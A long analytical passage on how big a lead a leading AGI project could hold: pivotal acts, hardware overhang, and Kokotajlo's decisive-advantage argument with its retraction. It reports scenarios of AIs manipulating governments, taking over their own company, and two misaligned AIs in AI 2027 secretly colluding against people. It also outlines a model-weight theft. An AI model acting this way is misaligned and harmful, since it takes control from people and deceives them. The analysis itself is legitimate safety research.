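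A third commenter proposed, as a compromise, that nobody should found a company in order to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning team that finds itself able to carry one out should do so. He argued that this would not make the race worse, because people who want power will seize it whatever the norm is, and well-meaning teams would be happy for any one of them to succeed. Each team would still have to compare the risk that its own AI was unsafe with the risk that someone else would build a worse one while it waited. It would act too early if it underestimated its lead and too late if it overestimated it.

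### How much time an act would buy

A common example of a pivotal act is an AGI making microscopic machines to melt the world's AI chips. One critic asked what the team would do the next day. Every government would treat it as an enemy, countries would rebuild their chip factories, and the race would continue with more hostility than before.

Others replied that melting the chips once would not count as a pivotal act, because the act must also prevent people from making new ones. They suggested machines that keep destroying chips and are hard to eradicate, or an AI that persuades people to support a ban. The critic thought any of these would make the team something like a world government, and that the team would need an AI that could defeat or manipulate every state without causing a disaster. He doubted that such an AI would be much easier to make safe than one that people could trust with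 anything. If he was right, a pivotal act would lose its main attraction, which was that a limited and therefore safer AI could do it.

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act does not specify how long the effect must last. Yudkowsky compared AI development to dealing a deck of cards that contains a few aces, which represent superintelligences. Slowing the dealing by 1 per cent is not pivotal, because the aces are still dealt. However, his list of possible pivotal acts includes temporarily preventing hostile superintelligences.

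A temporary act must fit within the lead, and the delay it creates must last longer than the research needed to make a much more powerful AI safe. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said that alignment would not be solved in a few years, and that he placed more hope in making people more intelligent. If he is right, a project might use a two-year lead perfectly, gain five more years for everyone, and still fail. Running copies of researchers as fast software would avoid this problem by shortening the time the research takes.

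### From a longer lead to an international halt

By 2022 MIRI's leaders no longer thought their research could be ready in time. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, commented on Yudkowsky's checklist that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, felt their past alignment research had failed. Some of it was still making progress, but too slowly to be ready when they expected AGI. A MIRI employee commenting on the organization's fundraising appeal (MIRI 2025) still thought the large research effort of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing.

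MIRI spent part of 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and writing up its views for other people. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made policymakers much more willing to discuss human extinction. In 2023 MIRI made policy its first objective. It wanted the major governments to agree to stop progress towards AI smarter than people.

The length of the lead matters much less under such an agreement, because a careful project doesn't need to finish ahead of a careless one if neither may continue. The agreement would also have to cover chips and research, so unlike a promise among the leaders, it would address the spread of AGI to weaker actors. If the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is right, it makes no difference which project comes first.

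For a halt to work, governments would have to find secret projects before they finished, and the halt would have to last until people knew how to build such an AI safely, which Yudkowsky estimated would take more than a few years. Governments would also have to cooperate in a way that he had told Critch in 2022 was impossible in real life. MIRI wanted to try anyway because public opinion had changed, though it thought opinion would have to change a good deal further.

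## The argument that spare hardware would put rivals close behind

MIRI expected weaker and weaker actors to become able to build AGI as chips got cheaper and methods improved. An older version of that worry is that the world might have enough computers for AGI before anyone knows how to program it. The first project to work that out would then have many rivals who already had the hardware and lacked only the knowledge.

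AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page by a group that studies the future of AI, gives the usual definition. A hardware overhang exists if there is enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the software. If the software instead arrives while the hardware is still very expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

Spare hardware would let rivals start sooner, which shortens the first project's lead. But it would also let the leader run many copies of its AGI at once, which shortens its takeoff, so a shorter lead may still be decisive.

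### Where the idea came from

Several AI researchers had predicted human-level AI from trends in hardware. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) restates their argument. The researchers argued that computers more powerful than a human brain would be cheap within a few decades, that someone would probably write the software within twenty years after that, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

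Critics usually attacked the step from hardware to software. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg summarised the talk he and Shulman had given on the subject. Since 1970, computing power had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, yet AI had improved far less. Sandberg suggested that the field might be waiting for rare insights, which extra staff do little to speed up. He thought 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten.

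He then argued that if hardware is holding AGI back, the first one will run on about the largest computer its builders can afford. They will have little computing power left for more copies, and growth will at first be no faster than the supply of new chips. If software is holding it back, chips will keep improving while researchers look for the missing insight, and there will be enough computing power to run many copies when they find it. He concluded that people who think the software is very hard should expect AGI to come late and the takeoff to be sharp.

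Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before Soares, used the idea in a 2012 paper with Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom called it "computing overhang" and gave it and self-improvement as the two reasons why machines might take control from people suddenly. Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* to argue for a fast takeoff. As Grace summarises his chapter in *Superintelligence 6*, a project might find one last key insight when everything else was ready, and then grow by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware.

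The term has since acquired other meanings. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that its author asked some friends what the term meant and got different answers. The main meanings differ in what is plentiful.

| Source | What is plentiful |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts, reference page | Computers on which to run many copies of a new AI |
| LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* | Existing computers, because a new method uses them far more efficiently |
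| AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* | Computing power that leading labs could quickly add to their training runs |
| A comment on *Taboo "compute overhang"* | Room for an AGI to get more intelligence out of the same computers by improving its own methods |

Training, the long computation that produces an AI model, takes far more computing power than running one copy of the finished model. A second project therefore needs many more computers to build its own AGI than to run a stolen copy. The original definition of an overhang covers only running an AGI, so an overhang in that sense doesn't guarantee that anyone else can train one.

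### How spare hardware shortens the lead

The argument that rivals would be close behind goes as follows.

1. Chips get cheaper until many companies and governments own enough of them to build an AGI, though none of them knows how.
2. One project finds the missing insight.
3. Others get the insight through a leak or theft, or find it themselves.
4. They can start at once, because they already have the computers.
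5. Every further year of cheaper chips adds to the number of organisations that could do the same.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote that if one team had built an AGI and safely confined it, other teams were "probably not far behind them". They gave no figure for the gap and did not connect this remark to computing overhang, which they had discussed only as a cause of a sudden transition.

The third step is the weakest. Sandberg expected an overhang only if insights were rare and hard to speed up, but in that case a second team would also struggle to find the insight independently. If thousands of researchers have missed something for thirty years, a rival is unlikely to find it three months after the leader does, unless recent published work has brought several teams close to it. News that someone had succeeded would help rivals, as it did after Hiroshima, but a short lead would depend mostly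 on leaks.

A single insight is about the easiest kind of secret to leak. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a post on the lessons of atomic spying for AI, distinguishes explicit knowledge, which can be written down, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work. Spies can pass on both, but tacit knowledge is harder to pass on. The post expects spies to shorten a leader's lead, and suggests that they might act out of nationalism, for money, or because they believe software should be open. It also says the penalties for spying are lower in private companies, where most AI development happens. If AGI depends on many small engineering skills, a spy with one document can't give a rival much.

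### How the same hardware speeds up the leader

Muehlhauser and Bostrom thought AIs could spread across spare hardware until they outnumbered people, and that they might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. Spare hardware would also remove one obstacle to the kind of takeoff Hanson doubted. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes Hanson's description of a small team with tiny resources that finds one big innovation in AI software. Without spare hardware, that team would still need the money for an enormous computer.

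A project that trains its own AGI gets some spare hardware automatically. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) estimated that if developers reach AGI with something like today's language models, the computers that trained it could run millions of copies at once. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a cluster of computers trains a model on 20 trillion words in 100 days, or 200 billion words a day. Training on a word takes about three times as much computing as running the model on it, so the same cluster could run the finished model on about 600 billion words a day, or roughly 7 million a second. That is enough for 700,000 copies working at ten words a second each. The real number would probably be lower, because computers are less efficient at producing new words one at a time than at processing existing text.

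Having 700,000 copies would not make research 700,000 times faster. Sandberg's doubts about adding more people apply to copies of an AGI too, since some experiments can't begin until others have finished. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the author treats useful research effort as the smaller of two quantities:

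effective research = the smaller of (research effort available, effort that the project can divide and coordinate)

In the past, tools for coordinating work usually improved fast enough to keep up with the supply of researchers. If an AGI's owners could add hundreds of thousands of researchers in a week, coordination might well limit the pace of research.

The leader might also have trouble getting other people's spare hardware. In Grace's reading group, Christiano described how a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world. He thought this was not too likely, and that it would matter much less if people saw it coming. An overhang would make computers more valuable at the same moment, and their owners would raise the price or keep them as soon as they understood why the leader wanted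 them. The leader would therefore have to buy or rent most of the hardware before revealing what it had.

Grace doubted that the hardware would still be spare, since a project would probably be using it already. The 2018 critique of Bostrom's book gave the same reason. Any spare hardware would also speed up the project only once. A commenter replied that an AGI might earn or steal resources that its builders had never had, but added that this made sense only if the builders were a few people in a basement, not something like a Manhattan Project.

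### An example with slow and fast leaks

Which of the two effects is larger depends on how long the insight stays secret. In an example with invented numbers, turning the first AGI into a superintelligence takes 12,500 researcher-years of work that copies can divide among themselves, plus three months of steps they must do one after another. Each copy works at the speed of one human researcher. The leader can run 50,000 copies if hardware is plentiful, but only 5,000 if it is scarce.

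takeoff = work to share out / number of copies + steps that copies cannot share

The takeoff lasts 6 months with plentiful hardware and 33 months with scarce hardware. A rival that has the insight needs three months to train its own AGI. If hardware is scarce, it also needs 18 months to get the computers.

lead = time until the insight leaks + time to get computers + time to train

| Insight leaks after | Scarce hardware (takeoff of 33 months) | Plentiful hardware (takeoff of 6 months) |
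|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Lead of 22 months, so the rival reaches AGI 11 months before the leader finishes | Lead of 4 months, so the rival reaches AGI 2 months before the leader finishes |
| 6 months | Lead of 27 months, so the rival reaches AGI 6 months before the leader finishes | Lead of 9 months, so the leader finishes 3 months before the rival reaches AGI |
| 18 months | Lead of 39 months, so the leader finishes 6 months before the rival reaches AGI | Lead of 21 months, so the leader finishes 15 months before the rival reaches AGI |

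The leader finishes its takeoff before the rival has an AGI if it can keep the secret for more than three months with plentiful hardware, or more than a year with scarce hardware. On these numbers the overhang helps the leader, because it takes 27 months off the takeoff and only 18 off the lead. The overhang would hurt the leader if rivals otherwise needed three years to get the computers.

The result also depends on how long the steps take that copies can't split among themselves. If those steps took a year instead of three months, the leader with plentiful hardware would have to keep its secret for a year as well. A rival that reaches AGI before the leader finishes its takeoff is still behind. In the top right cell of the table, for example, the leader is two-thirds of the way through its takeoff when the rival starts.

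If the rival steals the finished AGI, it can skip the training too. A comment on the AI Impacts blog points out that a single training run could take the world from nobody having some capability to anyone with the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) running many copies of it. If a rival steals the weights after a month, the leader's lead is one month, and the rival could run just as many copies if it has enough computers.

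### Whether the hardware was spare in 2025

The leading developers of the mid-2020s were much closer to Sandberg's hardware-limited case than to an overhang. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, attributes most of the past half-decade's progress to increases in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and spending on large training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year. As Grace had predicted, developers whose spending grows this fast are not leaving cheap computers idle.

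Growth that fast favours a few rich actors. If a developer matched the leader's budget in 2023 and never increased it, the leader would be spending about fourteen times as much after three years of 2.4-fold annual growth. When Epoch AI searched for models at the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, it looked most thoroughly at seven developers known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance.

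By March 2023 only OpenAI had trained a model, GPT-4, with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. But by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted over 30 models at that scale. Models trained with at least a hundredth as much computation were more common still. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* lists two models above 10^23 operations in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, plus another 94 that had probably passed that threshold.

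These figures count models, and one company can train several, so the number of capable developers was smaller. Epoch AI found some of the lesser-known models by searching for high scores on public tests, which would miss any project that kept its results secret. Even so, the counts suggest that more than two or three organisations could afford to follow a leader whose AGI needed no more computing power than GPT-4. If it needed a hundred times more, most of them could not afford to follow.

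Larger training runs may not always be worth the money. In late 2024 headlines claimed that companies were no longer getting enough from them, and many people were disappointed by GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Transformer's article argued that the race to build bigger models was not over. If the returns ran out, a follower with a smaller cluster would catch up more easily, because extra chips would give the leader very little advantage.

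Access to chips also depends on where a developer is. A few factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China. In the example above, such restrictions could give the leader plenty of hardware while its rival needed 18 months to get computers. Even if the insight leaked after one month, the rival would be 22 months behind a leader that needed only six. The leader would be in a better position than in either column of the table.

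The controls don't slow rivals in the United States, and they have not kept Chinese developers out of large-scale training. Epoch AI found that the United States had produced over half of the known models above 10^23 operations and China a quarter, and that China's share had been growing. These figures don't show how many chips Chinese developers would have had without the controls. But developers short of chips have an extra reason to find methods that need fewer.

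### Better methods and catching up

Better software can speed up a computation as much as better chips can, and sometimes far more. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* cites a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers on a standard problem in production planning. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving it. Faster chips account for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

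By a rough estimate, better methods cut the computing power language models need for a given level of performance by a factor of three to four every year. At the lower rate, the requirement falls 81-fold in four years, so matching GPT-4 would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations by 2027. By 2024, 127 models had already passed a scale close to that. This calculation does not include the effect of cheaper chips.

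Efficiency gains make an old result much easier to copy, but they don't necessarily bring the second project closer to the first. If everyone publishes their methods, the leader uses the same gains to train something better. If the leader keeps its best methods secret, a rival with identical chips gets less out of them. Efficiency gains would shorten the lead mainly if the leader stopped at some level of ability, as MIRI expected a careful project to do. The longer it waited, the easier it would become for others to build an AGI like the one it already had.

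Software might improve much faster after AGI. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that once AI can do all AI research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even with no new hardware. The leader would then get the benefit of an overhang without any idle chips, by improving its own inefficient methods. This is the last meaning of "overhang" in the table of definitions.

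The best objection to a software intelligence explosion, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that AI research needs chips for experiments as well as researchers. Copies of the AGI would compete with their own experiments for computing power. It is hard to tell from past progress how much a shortage of chips would slow research, because developers were adding researchers and chips at the same time. A rival with as many chips as the leader should stay fairly close if experiments are the limit, but if good ideas are the limit, the leader's copies could open a wide gap before the rival had copies of its own.

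### Rules that would create an overhang

Sandberg worried most about a late breakthrough, after decades of disappointment had left nobody prepared. To prevent one, he considered slowing the improvement of chips, but doubted that anyone would want to. He preferred speeding up brain emulation, hoping it would arrive while hardware was still the limiting factor. He admitted that neuroscience might hold emulation back instead, in which case emulation would have a hardware overhang too.

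By 2023 the discussion was mostly about governments limiting the size of training runs. According to *Cruxes for overhang*, such a limit would lead to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifted or evaded it, and if progress could then catch up to where it would have been without the limit. Evasion matters more for the lead than a general lifting, which would let all the large developers scale up together. A developer that secretly broke the limit could train a far larger model than its law-abiding rivals and gain a long lead without any new insight.

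The size of that lead would depend on how many chips had accumulated in the meantime, so if a halt on training let factories keep making chips, the potential gain from cheating would grow every year. One member of Grace's reading group suggested in 2014 that an international agreement might restrict AGI to a fixed amount of hardware for a time, though he thought this would need theoretical results that nobody had yet.

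## Kokotajlo's argument that a short lead could be decisive, and his retraction

Christiano thought the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects trading with and copying one another, rather than the sudden takeoff that spare hardware might allow. People who agreed with him usually concluded that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, accepted the forecast for the sake of argument but rejected the conclusion. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he put the chance that one project would be able to gain such an advantage at 30 per cent or more, even in Christiano's gradual, economy-wide takeoff.

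### Thirty years of progress in a few months

Kokotajlo began by imagining wars between countries from different years. He borrowed Elo ratings from chess, in which a player who is 400 points ahead wins about 90 per cent of the time. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have been 400 points ahead of the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. His main example was Germany in 1939, transported to 1910 with its army and factories. He also pointed out that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that fighter planes could shoot down planes 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition.

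Kokotajlo then shortens the required lead in proportion to the pace of change. If a 30-year lead was decisive at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, then a 3-year lead would be decisive in a world changing 10 times faster, and a lead of 0.3 years, or about four months, would be decisive in a world changing 100 times faster.

The conversion assumes that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion to how much progress speeds up. Kokotajlo supported this by arguing that a 30-year lead was probably not enough for most of human history, when technology changed slowly, but was enough after about 1750. That comparison shows that the necessary lead shrank, but it can't show that the lead shrank in proportion. He later wrote that he would love to see data on the question.

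The naval example is also weaker than it looks. A commenter recalled that when a new type of battleship appeared, every country with capable shipyards switched to it and the arms race began again. A fleet of new ships can beat any number of old ones, but only until the rival launches its own. Another commenter noticed that the argument had moved from countries to companies. Germany in 1939 had a whole economy 30 years ahead of 1910, whereas an AI company would be ahead in one technology and would still buy everything else from a less advanced economy. An aircraft manufacturer sent back 30 years, for example, could not get the alloys and engines it needed. The commenter thought Kokotajlo's conclusion still held, because AI has more uses than aeroplanes do.

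### Getting ahead without out-inventing the world

Kokotajlo often heard the objection that a project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined to take over the world. Hanson and Christiano had both argued something similar. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use all published ideas and its own hoarded ones.

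Suppose the world finds 200 ideas a year. The leading project finds 10 of them and the second project finds 8, and both keep them secret. The other projects find 182 and publish them all. After five years, 910 ideas are public, so the leader can use 960 and the second project 950. The leader is ahead of everyone, though it made only 5 per cent of the discoveries, and its lead over the second project grows by two ideas a year.

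The objection as stated fails in this model, because a project can have the best technology in the world without producing most of it. But the model doesn't show that the project will be far ahead. In this example the second project gets 190 ideas a year, so the leader's margin of 10 ideas is a lead of about 19 days. Kokotajlo expected the margin to grow much faster once ideas sped up research, because the project with the most ideas would then also find new ones fastest.

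To stay ahead, the leader also has to keep its ideas secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly during the takeoff, because companies would still employ people and use roughly the same internet. If research went 10 times faster and leaks did not, a company could get much further ahead before a secret got out. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and skilled knowledge. Kokotajlo thought one AI project would leak far less than a whole economy.

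He was also not very worried about money. DeepMind had never made a profit and, by his account, was losing about a billion dollars a year, so he thought a project could run on investors' money for five years or so without selling its best ideas. Christiano, who had long expected leaders to sell their technology, replied in the comments that a project that refuses to sell will have less money for research and fall behind. Another commenter added that if AI were making the economy grow that fast, AI research would take perhaps a tenth of all output, and even Google could not pay for its share without selling something.

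Kokotajlo accepted much of this. Investors rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor three years later, because everyone else had been growing at the same speed. He suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the fast-growing economy and spending the money on a secret project. The commenter also suggested that the leader could avoid it more easily by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine.

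Rivals might instead unite and refuse to share their research with the leader. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to form because he believed AI research depended on rare, clever people talking to each other. He added that a successful coalition would be another project, and might gain the decisive advantage itself.

He ended the post with a story in which the leading AI companies stop publishing and the best of them is a year ahead. Spying and sales cut the lead to six months, but by then six months is "like a 15-150 year lead" in the Industrial Revolution. By his own conversion, six months should equal 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times faster, which is in the upper half of Christiano's range.

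### Looking for three-year leads

The argument also depends on leads of up to three years being possible. While preparing a follow-up, Kokotajlo asked LessWrong readers for examples of companies or research projects about three years or more ahead of their nearest competitors. He excluded niches where nobody else was competing and especially wanted cases that resembled AGI, for instance because the technology helped to improve itself. He would have liked solid statistics most of all.

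He got no statistics. The most useful examples were these:

- **Google's search engine.** One reader thought that even a competitor with unlimited money would need more than three years to match it, and that DuckDuckGo had been trying for over a decade with much less.
- **Xerox PARC.** In the 1970s and early 1980s, this laboratory gave each researcher a personal computer and invented Ethernet and the desktop interface. It lost its advantage when other companies sold personal computers in such numbers that no laboratory could stay better equipped than its customers.
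- **Crewed flight to the Moon.** NASA might be 50 years ahead, but the reader who suggested it thought this was mostly because other countries had decided that the trip wasn't worth the cost.
- **Software for analysing very large maps and networks.** Another reader claimed that a handful of people had kept a lead of more than ten years by publishing almost nothing.

The reader who mentioned NASA warned that it is hard to tell a project that is far ahead from one that has gone off on a tangent. Well-funded rivals may be waiting to see whether the goal is worth pursuing. The mapping software is hard to assess because few people outside the field know about it, and it is close to the kind of niche Kokotajlo had ruled out. Google is the best example because it had serious competitors and used data from its users to improve. But most of its lead came from enormous investment in infrastructure,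 which a rival could see but would need years to copy, whereas secret ideas do not take years to copy once they are out.

Kokotajlo still thought that leads of 0.3 to 3 years were reasonably common, and Bostrom's table of technology races supports this. But neither the table nor the answers show that a lead survives a period in which everyone speeds up, and the lead at PARC did not survive one.

### The mistake

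Kokotajlo had promised an improved version of his post within two weeks. He never finished it, because while working on it he found a big mistake in the original argument. By January 2021 he had explained the mistake in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) and asked LessWrong's users not to vote for the original post in their annual selection of the best writing of 2019.

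He first restated the argument more carefully, saying that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years at the start of a gradual takeoff would be decisive if the leader kept it for a few years. He also listed the forces that would help or hurt the leader.

| Forces that shorten a lead | Forces that lengthen a lead |
|---|---|
| A project that doesn't sell its innovations loses income, and others may outcompete it | A project that hoards its innovations is the only one able to use them |
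| Spies, hackers, leaks and departing staff | Big companies slow their competitors, for example by lobbying for rules that make it hard to enter the market |
| | The known leader attracts talent and investment |
| | Success feeds on itself, for example when more users provide more data |

From this list, Kokotajlo had judged that the lead was, if anything, more likely to grow. He had left out a force that shrinks the lead and may be stronger than all the others. When everyone's progress speeds up, a lead measured in time automatically gets shorter.

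He explained this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As with Bostrom's two cyclists, the distance between them grows while the three seconds stay the same. The same happens when every project hoards all its ideas, because each speeds up only when its own technology is good enough.

Now suppose that a strong wind behind both cars supplies 90 per cent of the acceleration. The cars then speed up at the same time instead of at the same point on the road. If they are travelling at 10 metres a second, three seconds apart, there are 30 metres between them. If the wind suddenly pushes both to 100 metres a second, the rear car covers those 30 metres in 0.3 seconds.

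Kokotajlo's case was a leader that finds 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 per cent from public research. The following numbers are invented, but the proportions are his:

1. Before the takeoff, the leader gains 100 ideas a year, of which 90 are public. Its rival finds nothing for itself and gets only the 90.
2. The leader starts three years ahead, which means it has 270 ideas that the rival lacks.
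3. All research becomes ten times faster. The rival now gets 900 ideas a year and would need less than four months to collect 270.
4. The leader's own staff now find 100 ideas a year. After three years it is 570 ideas ahead, which is worth about seven and a half months.
5. To be three years ahead again, it needs a hoard of 2,700 ideas, which would take it more than 24 years to build up.

At the old pace, a 30-year lead would also have been worth the 2,700 ideas in the last step. Kokotajlo's standard for a decisive lead is therefore the same number of ideas at either pace, and a project that enters the takeoff three years ahead has only a tenth of what it needs. The 2019 post had in effect multiplied the project's hoard of ideas by ten without justification. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year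 lead during the twentieth century. Grace had made a related point about Bostrom's book when she noted that rivals can read the same papers.

The share of ideas that the leader finds for itself makes a great difference.

| Share of new ideas the leader finds itself | Lead just after research speeds up tenfold | Lead three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Under 4 months | About 7½ months |
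| 30 per cent | Under 4 months | About 19 months |
| 50 per cent | Under 4 months | About 40 months |

These figures overstate the leader's advantage because they are based on a rival that makes no discoveries and steals nothing. But they also leave out any effect of the leader's extra ideas on the speed of its research. A project responsible for half of its own progress regains a three-year lead within three years, while one responsible for a tenth falls far short.

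### What survived the retraction

One LessWrong user thought Kokotajlo was being too hard on himself, since the flaw had only a marginal effect and the title's claim still held. Kokotajlo agreed that a gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage. But he thought his main argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely a takeoff spread, the more strongly this force would work against any single leader.

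Kokotajlo kept two parts of the 2019 argument: the conversion from 30 years to between 3 and 0.3 years, and the claim that leads of that length are common. He also suggested that takeoff might be uneven. If a single company did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough. On the figures above, a 30 per cent share gives a lead of 19 months when the leader needs 36, so he must have been relying on feedback, a faster takeoff, or the company growing its share.

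Another user defended the original point about secrecy. If it takes as long as ever for a secret to leak while research goes ten times faster, then the leader is holding ten times as many secrets at any moment. A short calculation shows how far this helps. Suppose that every idea the leader finds reaches its rivals after a fixed delay. The leader is then ahead only by what it has found itself during that delay, so

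lead = share of new ideas that the leader finds itself × time an idea stays secret

The formula doesn't include the speed of research, so the lead stops shrinking, but it is short. If ideas take two years to leak, the longest delay that Ord expected for an AI project's key ideas, a leader that finds 10 per cent of its ideas itself is about two and a half months ahead. By Kokotajlo's conversion, that lead is decisive only if progress is 150 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. A leader that finds 30 per cent is about seven months ahead, which is decisive at 50 times. Christiano's range ends at 100 times. If ideas leak after two months instead, even the leader that finds 30 per cent is only 18 days ahead and needs progress to be 600 times faster.

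Kokotajlo's estimate of 30 per cent is therefore reasonable for a project with excellent security, and far too low for one with the security of an ordinary company. He thought slow leaks would "probably" make a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but was unsure whether they could overcome the automatic shrinking of the lead.

Kokotajlo admitted to being confused by history, in which the balance of power has been rapidly upset many times. Christiano had already agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and doubted only that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he had always imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, helped by better technology, rather than fighting the United States. The company's own AIs would probably have taken over the company first. Small groups often gain control of large ones, and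 neither the Elo ratings nor the count of ideas measures their ability to do it.

### The gap in AI 2027

Six years after the original post, Kokotajlo returned to short leads in much more detail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive, drawing on about 25 role-playing exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. In the story, the leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, its Chinese rival is DeepCent, and OpenBrain's models are called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on.

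The story measures research speed with a multiplier, where 10 means that a company finds better methods ten times as fast as it would without AI. The multiplier doesn't apply to growth in computing power, which has supplied about half of past progress and continues at its normal rate, so AI progress as a whole speeds up only about fivefold.

| Date in the story | DeepCent's distance behind | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier |
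|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Not stated | 1.5 | Not stated |
| Mid-2026 | About 6 months | Not stated | Not stated |
| January 2027 | Not stated | 3 | Not stated |
| March 2027 | Not stated | 4 | Not stated |
| June 2027 | Not stated | 10 | Not stated |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 25 | 10 |
| September 2027 | 2 months | 50 | Not stated |

Kokotajlo and Lifland based the six-month gap on two real models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was competitive with a model OpenAI had released only a month earlier. They reasoned that the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably had a comparable model internally for some months. They imagined OpenBrain's other competitors as three to nine months behind.

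In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, a third of its lag a year earlier, but the difference between the two companies' systems is larger. At early 2026 speeds, six months of OpenBrain's work equals about nine months of ordinary research. Between June and August 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so two months of its work equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary research. At September's speed, two months would equal about eight years.

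This repeats Kokotajlo's conversion without the mistake. Most of OpenBrain's progress in 2027 comes from its own AIs, which nobody else has, so little of that progress carries over to its rival. DeepCent reaches a multiplier of 10 in August because its own AIs are then about as good as OpenBrain's were in June.

DeepCent also falls further behind, because it has about half as much computing power and would need more than two months to repeat what OpenBrain did in two. In the version of the story where OpenBrain keeps racing, the gap widens to three months by November.

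By the 2019 standard of a 30-year lead, a two-month lead would not be decisive until research ran 180 times faster. The comparison is loose, because the multiplier covers only AI methods and the 2019 argument covered all technology. American defence officials in the story worry that a six-month lead in AI might be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in a cyberwar, but OpenBrain's lead is shorter than that.

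The multiplier exaggerates the leader's advantage, because if AIs make research 100 times faster, they also reach the limits of the current approach 100 times sooner. Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave the example of a training cost that would halve every few days, but only five to ten times before it levelled off. While a leader is stuck at such a limit, its follower can catch up. By September, OpenBrain is approaching the limits of Agent-4's design. The lead keeps its value only if the leader quickly finds a new approach.

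### What the stolen model gave China

DeepCent would be much further behind without theft. By early 2026 in the story, a stolen copy of Agent-1 would let China do research nearly 50 per cent faster. Chinese leaders expect to succeed only once before OpenBrain improves its security, so they have to choose between stealing Agent-1 and waiting for something better. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which OpenBrain was still training in January.

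AI 2027 describes a plausible way to steal the model. An insider's credentials give the thieves access to about 25 servers, and each server sends out about 4 per cent of the model. The theft takes less than two hours. DeepCent then spends about a month using Agent-2 to get its mixed and partly smuggled chips to work together efficiently.

The theft takes DeepCent from perhaps six months or more behind to roughly level with OpenBrain's best finished model, but by August DeepCent is two months behind again and working at about half OpenBrain's pace. It has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, against 20 per cent for OpenBrain and 70 per cent for all American companies. The Americans have made a second theft much harder and caught the last Chinese spy, so DeepCent has to train its own models from then on.

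Russia steals American methods throughout the story and gains very little, because it has no strong AGI project to use them in. Even a rival that can use what it steals shortens the lead permanently only if it can keep stealing.

### Whether the lead is decisive in the story

In the scenario, OpenBrain has an AI in August 2027 that can do all of a top AI researcher's work, and in December it has superintelligence. A rival three months behind would have only the AI that can match a top researcher when OpenBrain reached superintelligence. Bostrom's rule compares the lead with the length of the takeoff's fast final stretch. That stretch takes about four months here, so DeepCent enters it before OpenBrain finishes.

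The outcome fits the rule. In the racing version, the Chinese AI is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, and soon afterwards OpenBrain's is far better than any human in every field. Neither country conquers the other. The two AIs, both of which have aims their builders did not intend, make a secret agreement against people.

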